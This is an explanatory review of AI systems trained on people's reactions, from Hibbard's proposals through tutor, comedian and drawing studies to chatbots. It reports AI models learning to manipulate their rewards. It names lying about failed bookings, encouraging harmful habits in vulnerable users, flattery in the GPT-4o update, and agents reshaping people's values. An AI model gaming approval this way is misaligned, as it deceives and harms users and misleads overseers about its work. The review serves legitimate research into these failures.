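*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard's replacement for his 2001 proposal, deals with an agent that can change what people want. The agent has a model of each person, including a utility function that gives any future a number between 0 and 1. If the agent judges each future by the values people would have by then, it gains from making those values easier to satisfy. Hibbard therefore has it judge futures by the values people have now.

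Suppose a viewer gives a robot a reward of 1 for a sorted table and 0.1 for a messy one. The robot can try to sort the table, which works 70% of the time, or leave the mess and persuade the viewer to like it.

| Plan | By the viewer's later values | By the viewer's present values |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Leave the mess and change the viewer's taste | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The agent would evaluate a possible future by letting a simulated copy of the present person explore a simulation of it and rate it. Hibbard also gives more weight to improving the lives of people who give low ratings. He fixes the list of people whose ratings count, because the agent could otherwise gain by creating new people who were easy to please.

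In theory, this removes the incentive that Hibbard had acknowledged. It requires an accurate model of everyone concerned, and Hibbard (2019) grants that the agent is not practically computable. A camera that records only smiles could not provide such a model, because it cannot capture a person's reaction to a future they have not yet experienced.

People also change their minds for good reasons, so Hibbard has the agent relearn their values regularly. If the agent foresees this, it may have a new reason to interfere. A future in which the viewer comes to like mess and the robot provides it is bad by the viewer's present values, so the agent gains by preventing the change. Hibbard leaves open how people today would rate futures in which their values have changed.

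### Proposed remedies

Designers of much simpler systems have several options. The table compares how they affect a robot that could hold up a picture of a smile, joke while failing, or change what its viewer wants.

| Remedy | Picture of a smile | Joking while failing | Changing the viewer's wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition | Removes the gain | Robot learns it sooner | No effect |
| Long-term satisfaction as the target | No effect by itself | Reduces the gain | No effect |
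| Frozen predictor | Robot may exploit the predictor's errors instead | No effect if the recordings include jokes | Removes the gain |
| Small feedback weight | Works if the task's own reward is correct | Works if the task's own reward is correct | Works if the task's own reward is correct |
| Reactions as evidence | No direct gain, but may mislead the robot | No direct gain, but may mislead the robot | Also needs present values as the standard |

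Hibbard's confidence in recognition looks more reasonable now than in 2006. *Varieties of doom* argues, against Bostrom, that AI systems will probably understand what people mean by a goal before they become superintelligent. But understanding alone does not remove the incentive. Soares compares such a system to people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. If a robot's training rewards smiles, knowing that its viewer wants sorted cans may just help it predict which jokes will distract from the mess. Understanding helps when designers use it to define the reward, for example by having the system judge whether the cans are in the right bin.

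In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell objected on the mailing list that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's reward by leaving people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard answered that the target should be long-term life satisfaction. Most people would not call someone in the state Powell described satisfied with their life, because they look for things like activity, love and meaningful work in a satisfying life.

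A longer view helps against jokes, since a viewer who laughed on Monday may be annoyed by the unsorted rubbish on Friday. But it also makes feedback scarce. A decoder that is right 75% of the time needs about 14 readings per action to separate good work from bad, so with one reading a week, comparing two ways of working would take more than six months. Hibbard's 2012 note also says that even a machine that values long-term life satisfaction would modify people.

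Hibbard's first design had a fixed recogniser, much like the frozen networks that McDuff and Kapoor used to reward a simulated car. With a fixed recogniser, the robot gains nothing by changing a particular viewer's tastes, but it would still tell jokes if the training recordings included them. Hibbard gave up this design because a fixed recogniser can't adapt as people and the world change.

Suppose the task itself gives the robot 1 point for sorting properly and 0 for failing. With a feedback weight of α, sorting earns 1 + 0.6α and joking earns 0.8α, so joking earns more only if α is above 5. At the weights of 0.1 to 0.7 that Kim and colleagues tried, this robot would sort.

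That protection comes entirely from the task's reward. If the bin has a cheap sensor that gives 1 point for any object, the robot has to learn from the viewer that bottles don't belong there:

| Action | Sensor | Smiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin a can | 1 | 60% | 1 + 0.6α |
| Bin a bottle | 1 | 20% | 1 + 0.2α |
| Bin a bottle and tell a joke | 1 | 80% | 1 + 0.8α |

With any positive weight α, the robot learns to prefer cans to bottles, and bottles with jokes even more. A smaller α slows the learning of both preferences equally. Fading the weight to zero, as Xu's team did, eventually removes the incentive but leaves the robot with the faulty sensor.

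### Reactions as evidence about the task

The most promising remedy is to stop rewarding agents for smiles and use smiles only to learn what the viewer wants. Durant Schoon came close to this in the 2003 discussion, when he told Hibbard that he saw happiness as a signal that a goal had been achieved, rather than as the goal itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general case in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he recommends building machines that are explicitly uncertain about people's objectives. EMPATHIC's live agent already used viewers' faces this way, to work out how they ranked the objects in the game.

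The earlier example had two candidate reward functions, "cans only" (+2 for a can, −1 for anything else) and "clear the table" (+2 for any object). If the robot tells a joke and bins nothing, its reward is 0 under both, however much the viewer laughs, so it is no longer rewarded directly for eliciting smiles.

The smile still affects what the robot believes, but a joke can remove that effect. Suppose that without a joke, viewers smile after 20% of binned bottles if they want cans only and after 60% if they want the table cleared. With a joke, they smile 80% of the time in both cases. If the robot's model includes the joke, a smile is equally likely under both candidates, so the robot keeps its initial probability of 0.5 for each.

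If the model leaves out the joke, the robot attributes the smile to the bottle. Each smile then multiplies the odds of "clear the table" by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each straight face multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Five bottles with jokes would typically draw four smiles and one straight face. The odds become 3⁴ × 0.5 = 40.5, a probability of 98%, even if the viewer wanted only cans. The expected reward for binning another bottle rises from 0.5 to 1.9.

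Whether the robot learns to joke on purpose depends on how it chooses its actions. If it plans with its faulty model, it has no reason to joke, because the model contains no link between jokes and smiles. It may still joke by accident and draw the wrong conclusion from the smile that follows. But if the robot learns by trial and error, and is rewarded at each step according to its current beliefs, it can discover that steps after a joke bring more reward, which restores the incentive to joke. Everitt and Hutter describe this as shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy, and distinguish it from direct wireheading. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger in agents that learn a reward function while maximising it.

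Designers can't list every possible cause of a smile, so one precaution is to have the model assume that some smiles come from causes it doesn't include. If it assumes that on half of all steps something unrelated makes the viewer smile with a probability of 80%, each smile multiplies the odds of "clear the table" by only 1.4 and each straight face by 0.6. After five bottles with jokes, the probability of "clear the table" is then 70% instead of 98%. After twenty, with sixteen smiles, it reaches 97%. This assumption delays the error without preventing it, because the model treats the unknown causes as independent from step to step, but the robot jokes every time.

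A more effective method is to record what the robot does besides its task, including speaking, gesturing and turning towards the viewer, and to measure how people react to each behaviour when the quality of the work stays the same. Designers can do this before training by having the robot joke during both good and bad runs.

For brain signals, the omitted cause is often inattention. Suppose the decoder reports no ErrP after 20% of mistakes that the viewer sees and after 80% of correct actions. If the robot drops a bottle into the bin behind the viewer's back, the decoder will probably report no ErrP. A model that assumes the viewer is always watching would then quadruple the odds that bottles are acceptable, while one that includes where the viewer is looking would leave them unchanged.

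## User studies and deployed systems rewarded for reactions

An agent rewarded for pleased reactions might learn to elicit them instead of doing its task better. To test this, researchers have to measure people's reactions and the agent's results separately. A classroom experiment with a tutor robot came close to such a test, because the robot's reward depended on the children's facial expressions while its purpose was to help them learn Spanish.

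### A tutor robot in a preschool

For *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues placed a furry, teddy-bear-sized robot in three Boston-area preschool classrooms for two months. Thirty-four children aged three to five took turns playing a tablet game with the robot, helping an animated toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught the Spanish words, and the robot acted as a teammate that gave hints and encouragement and showed moods of its own.

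A phone beside the robot filmed the child's face, and a commercial program called Affdex turned the video into two numbers. Valence runs from −100 to 100 and measures how positive the expression looks. Engagement runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to measure how involved the child is. The robot's reward was

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

A neutral face with an engagement of 50 therefore gives a reward of 50. Each additional point of engagement adds 0.6 to the reward, and each additional point of valence adds 0.2.

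Whenever a child finished a task or ran out of time, the robot chose one of seven responses, such as showing excitement, laughing, yawning or doing nothing. It used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, to learn a separate value for each response in each of 24 situations. The situations differed in the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had just touched the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. The reward did not depend on the answers, so the robot would have learned to use a response that cheered children up even if it distracted them from the words.

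The researchers analysed data from 18 children. They left out seven who had played fewer than three times and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. Nine of the 18 played with a robot that learned, and the other nine played with a robot that kept its starting rules.

#### The children's mood

Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points among children with the learning robot and fell by 18 points among the others. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.025), though the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. The rise had a standard error of 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance, and the result depends mostly on the decline in the other group. Under the reward formula, a 25-point difference in valence corresponds to 5 points of reward.

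It is uncertain whether the learning robot made children happier, because the same program measured the outcome and supplied the reward. In Neuroscience News' *Social Robot Helps Kids Learn Through Personalized Interactions*, Gordon recalls that the children began hugging the robot and "making the expression it was making". If they copied its face, a robot that laughed more would have received higher valence scores whether or not the children felt better.

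The comparison robot was also at a disadvantage because its starting rules made it mirror the child's mood, with a bias towards negative moods when the child was wrong or had stopped playing. The learning robot chose at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that. Even if it had learned nothing, it would have been more varied than the comparison robot, and probably more cheerful after the child's mistakes. A third group with a robot that always chose at random would show how much the learning contributed.

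#### The children's learning

The children took a picture test on the Spanish words before and after the sessions. They learned some of the words, mostly those the game repeated most often, such as the words for "blue" and "monkey". But Gordon's team published no comparison of learning between the two groups, so the experiment does not show whether the robot that kept children in a better mood taught them any more or less. With nine children in each group, a statistical test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

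Two measures of the same face can move in opposite directions. In the ten seconds after the robot yawned, the children's valence rose and their engagement fell, perhaps because they found the yawn funny and lost track of the game. Under the reward formula, a yawn raises the reward only if valence rises by more than three times as much as engagement falls. If valence had been given more weight, the robot could have learned to yawn to make the children laugh.

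The rules the robot learned differed greatly from child to child and were still changing after seven sessions. The robot never detected a child in a lasting bad mood, so it could not learn how to respond to that mood.

*Learning on the Job* (2022) applies a similar method to a robot that works in public places for long periods. The robot detects how engaged people are and uses reinforcement learning to increase their engagement. A robot can hold people's attention without telling them anything useful, though engagement may seem a safer target than smiling because people rarely learn much from a guide they ignore.

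### Systems whose task is to please people

The incentive to elicit favourable reactions is mostly harmless when those reactions are what the person wants from the system, as when a robot comedian finds a better way to make its listener laugh.

#### Jokes

Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, tested a small robot comedian called Reeti. It had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, and could combine a grimace with a joke or a sound. The system used a webcam and a microphone to estimate how likely the listener was to be smiling and laughing. The robot's reward was the average of these two estimates from the punchline onward, and it learned which kinds of act worked best.

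Twenty-four students each watched two rounds of 25 acts. In one round the robot learned from their reactions, and in the other it chose acts at random. Half the students saw the learning round first.

The two versions amused the same people about equally. The paper reports a p-value of 0.022 for this comparison, but the difference and standard error it gives imply a one-sided p-value of about 0.22, which fits the researchers' conclusion that there was no effect.

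Weber's team did find an effect in the first round alone. The 12 students who started with the learning robot smiled and laughed more than the 12 who started with the random one, by 0.87 standard deviations (p = 0.02, apparently one-sided). But the same 12 also smiled and laughed more in the second round, when their robot was choosing at random. The researchers think that a good first impression lasted. Alternatively, this group may have happened to include more people who laugh easily. Both groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but that is a poor guide to how readily someone laughs at a robot. Comparing each student's two rounds avoids this problem and showed no effect, although a lasting first impression could have hidden one.

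The students' opinions did not closely follow their laughter either. On some questions, they rated the random robot funnier, which Weber's team attribute to its greater variety. The learning robot used one kind of act at least seven times for 88% of students, compared with 17% for the random robot. The learning robot's reward should fall once a kind of act becomes stale, but 25 acts give it little time to discover this. The timing was also imperfect, since some students got a joke only after the robot had started the next one.

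#### Drawings

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing. The researchers showed 334 drawings to 28 people, filmed their faces with webcams and trained a network to predict a viewer's expression from the 128 numbers. A second network then learned to adjust the numbers so that the first network predicted more amusement and contentment, and less concentration and sadness.

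The drawing program learned from predicted reactions, as did the simulated cars rewarded for a calm pulse. Jaques's team then tested the results on new people, which the driving researchers did not do. In a test with 76 viewers, the new drawings evoked significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original program's, though the differences were small. In another test, 79 people chose between pairs of drawings and preferred the new ones 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. These choices are explicit feedback, so they are good evidence that people liked the new drawings better, in line with the improved reactions.

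This happened even though many smiles had nothing to do with quality. People smiled at their own faces on the screen and at the idea of an AI that draws, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. If such smiles are equally common for all drawings, they add only noise. Viewers also looked sadder the more drawings they had seen, so a program that showed its best drawings last could have underrated them. The researchers avoided this in their tests by showing the two kinds of drawing in random order.

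The team chose which expressions to reward after a pilot study with seven people and 30 drawings. Quality ratings correlated with contentment at 0.58 and with concentration at −0.58. The published p-values fit a sample of 30, so each data point is probably one drawing averaged over several viewers, which would make it more reliable than a single reaction.

After training, the program's cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. This is a success if the aim is to draw cats that people like, but less clearly so if the aim is realism, because the program might have learned to add smiles just because smiling faces make people smile. Jaques and colleagues also suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressions of satisfaction would be less likely to act against people's interests, a hope similar to one Hibbard had given up in 2012.

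#### Comfortable distance

Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that adjusts how close it stands, how often it meets a person's gaze, and how fast and when it moves. It learns from small body movements people make without thinking. According to the team's longer 2008 article, the two signals are how much the person looks at the robot's face and how far the person moves. Someone who keeps stepping back is probably uncomfortable. In an experiment with 12 people, the robot adapted to individual preferences.

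The goal is to make people comfortable, and the robot usually has to do that to earn its reward. But it could also earn reward while alarming people, because an alarmed person may show the same two signals, standing still and looking at the robot. Asking people afterwards how comfortable they were would reveal this.

### Chatbots rewarded for cues in people's replies

Chatbots are a better test of whether good reactions can differ from good results, because a pleasant chat and a good conversation are similar but not identical. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) trained chatbots on cues in the text that real people typed. These cues are implicit feedback because the people were not trying to teach the bots, although they involve no faces or brain signals.

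The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies. They then rewarded new bots for five things:

- positive feelings in the person's reply, or a change from negative to positive;
- long conversations and many words from the person;
- laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha";
- similarity in meaning between the bot's message and the person's;
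- questions asked by the bot.

The new bots learned only from these records and had no contact with people until training was over. They could still learn what kind of message tends to get a happy reply.

#### Endless questions and constant cheerfulness

A bot that simply maximised this reward asked a question in every message and always used the maximum of 30 words. Most of what it wrote made no sense. The reward for questions made it easy to score well with such messages, since a bot can earn it whatever the person says.

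Jaques's team obtained more sensible bots by penalising them for departing from the language model they started with. For each word, the bot maximised

r/c + log p − log π

Here r is the reward, c is a number that makes the reward count less as it grows, p is the word's probability under the original model, and π is its probability under the new bot. If the original model gave a word a probability of 10% and the new bot gives it 50%, the last two terms add up to log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.61. Such a change is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward enough to offset this penalty.

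Bots with this penalty wrote readable sentences but became noticeably more polite, supportive and cheerful. One told a person who had only said hello that it was "so happy that you're not alone".

#### Better reactions without better ratings

Ninety paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy, so total scores could range from 5 to 35. The best bot with the penalty scored 14.7, compared with 11.9 for the basic bot that kept asking questions.

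The comparison with the original language model matters more, because that model was never rewarded for people's reactions. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that their trained bots drew better reactions than the original model but did not get better quality ratings. They think their rewards leave out part of what makes a conversation good. This is the clearest published case of reactions improving while quality did not, among studies where people reacted to a real system without meaning to teach it. The bots were no worse than the original, however, so at worst their cheerfulness did not help.

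The team also trained separate bots on one reward each, all with the penalty:

| What the bot was rewarded for | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings in replies | 15.4 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 |
| Words typed by the person | 13.7 |
| Changes from negative to positive feelings | 13.6 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.6 |
| Votes for or against a message | 13.0 |
| Laughter | 13.0 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.4 |

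Jaques's team conclude that implicit cues work better than votes, which people seldom cast. The bot rewarded for users' positive feelings scored higher than the one rewarded for votes, but each total has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so most of the other differences are too small to interpret. The bot rewarded for asking questions came second, although it didn't learn from people's reactions. The bot rewarded for laughter came near the bottom, partly because people rarely typed laughter.

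### Deliberate and simulated approval

Researchers have found much more serious harm in language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are explicit feedback, so the results apply to faces and brain signals only by analogy. They are still informative because the incentive is the same whichever reaction serves as the reward.

#### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used other language models to simulate users. Llama 3 8B, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely, talked to these simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to make conversations that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

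In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

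Williams's team had instructed the simulated users in these tasks to reward bad behaviour, which most real people might not do. They therefore reran the therapy task with a group in which only 2% of users could be won over this way. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everybody else sensible advice.

Small user studies would probably miss harm of this kind. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a study with 18 participants, like Gordon's, has about a 70% chance of including none of them. The danger may be greater for a household robot than for a language model trained on paid raters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about its raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. A robot that watches one family's faces every day gets plenty of information about each of them.

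The safeguards the researchers tried worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Similarly, filtering out a robot's obvious tricks in front of a camera might leave it using subtler ones.

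When the researchers gave the model a private space to think in, it also wrote reasons for its answers. It nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's own good. Reading an agent's stated reasons may therefore not reveal that it is trying to get approval.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

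The update had introduced several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In the terms used for robots, the feedback weight had become too large compared with the rest of the reward. OpenAI's diagnosis does not come from an experiment that changed one thing at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

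OpenAI had tested the model on a small group of users before releasing it, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company gave more weight to the users. A test that measures approval cannot detect a model that has become too good at getting approval. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a remedy Hibbard had proposed in 2006.

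### The missing experiment

The studies differ in who reacted, whether they meant to give feedback, and whether pleasing them was the task:

| System | Feedback | Source during training | Was pleasing people the task? | Reactions and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's tutor | Implicit: faces | Live children | No | Mood compared favourably with the other group; learning not compared |
| Weber's comedian | Implicit: smiles and laughter | Live listeners | Yes | More amusement, but only between groups |
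| Jaques's drawings | Implicit: faces | Predictor trained on recordings | Yes | Both improved |
| Jaques's chatbots | Implicit: text | Recorded conversations | Partly | Reactions improved, ratings did not |
| Williams's language models | Explicit | Simulated users | No | Approval rose and behaviour became harmful |
| GPT-4o update | Explicit | Real users' ratings | No | Users approved of a model that OpenAI had to withdraw |

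No published experiment appears to have tested elicitation directly with live implicit feedback. Such a test would reward an agent for a viewer's spontaneous reactions, let it choose between doing its task and pleasing the viewer in some other way, and measure both the reactions and how well it did the task. Gordon's experiment used this kind of reward and had a separate goal, but it did not compare learning. Weber's robot could not please viewers at the expense of its task, because its task was to make them laugh.

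The experiment would need only existing technology. Researchers could give a can-sorting robot a few jokes to tell, reward it for smiles and count the cans it sorts correctly. Comparing it with a second robot that tells the same jokes but gets no reward for smiles would show whether the reward made the first robot sort worse.

It would need a lot of time, though. In the earlier example of the joking robot, a decoder that is right 75% of the time needs 428 reactions to each way of working, which takes about 2.4 hours at one reaction every ten seconds. Even a perfect decoder would need 90 reactions to each, while Weber's students gave only 25 per round. A short study could find no elicitation because the robot had too little time to learn it, and the same robot might learn it after a few weeks in someone's home.

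### Commercial systems that respond to voices and faces

Hume AI, which the psychologist Alan Cowen founded in 2021, is the company whose plans came closest to rewarding AI for people's expressions. According to Tech Brew (2025), Cowen originally wanted to use people's emotional feedback to train large AI models, but the company then moved on to models that generate speech.

Hume AI's documents still describe a version of the original idea. On one page, the company says that its voice product, EVI, is "optimized for user satisfaction through reinforcement learning for human expression" and recognises frustration, excitement, hesitation and 48 other expressions in speech. In a company blog post, Cowen is quoted as saying that an AI can learn a person's preferences from signs of frustration and confusion in their voice. On an older page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, Hume AI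 invites customers to "optimize for happiness".

These phrases could describe two different methods. One rewards a model whenever a customer sounds satisfied, so the model can earn more reward by flattering the customer. The other rewards it for speaking in a voice that listeners have said they prefer, and does not use the customer's reactions in training. Contrary Research's profile of Hume describes something closer to the second method, with Hume adjusting its models towards preferred qualities of the human voice. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reports that Hume has experts label emotional cues in real conversations. Such labels can train a decoder, but they do not show whether its output was later used as a reward.

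In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Cowen and several of Hume's engineers as part of a licensing deal, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). The deal suggests that large AI companies value recognising emotion in voices, but it does not show that Google rewards any model for the emotions it detects.

Newer companies are also working on reading and producing expressions. Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI wants to teach AI what humans say without words* (2026) describes a Copenhagen startup whose models interpret signals such as tone of voice and body language. Models like these could decode reactions for a system that learns from them, but they could also have other uses, such as helping an assistant notice when someone is confused.

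*Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) presents an AI character from Nuance Labs that talks to people with a face and a voice. The company compared the timing of Emma's replies with recordings of people talking to each other. On 1,785 questions, Emma's timing overlapped with the human speaker's 89% of the time, while the next closest system reached 35%. The recordings were the company's own, which may have favoured its model. Human timing still has an advantage over customer satisfaction as a target, because an AI cannot get closer to human timing by charming the user.

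As of late 2026, companies sell systems that recognise expressions and systems that display them. No company appears to have published a test in which a product learned from customers' spontaneous expressions and then served those customers better. Companies may still train products this way in private, since they can record customers' voices during ordinary calls and have little reason to publish their reward functions.

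### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of Gordon's tutor would therefore probably be illegal in a European preschool. The ban does not cover private homes or emotions inferred from text, so it would not apply to a chatbot like Jaques's. It is less clear how the ban applies to a decoder that reports only whether a robot has made a mistake. In the United States, Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's law covers measurements of a person's nervous system but not information inferred from other sources, so it applies to EEG recordings but not to video of facial expressions. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company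 uses or intends to use it to identify someone, which a robot learning from error signals would not need to do. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.
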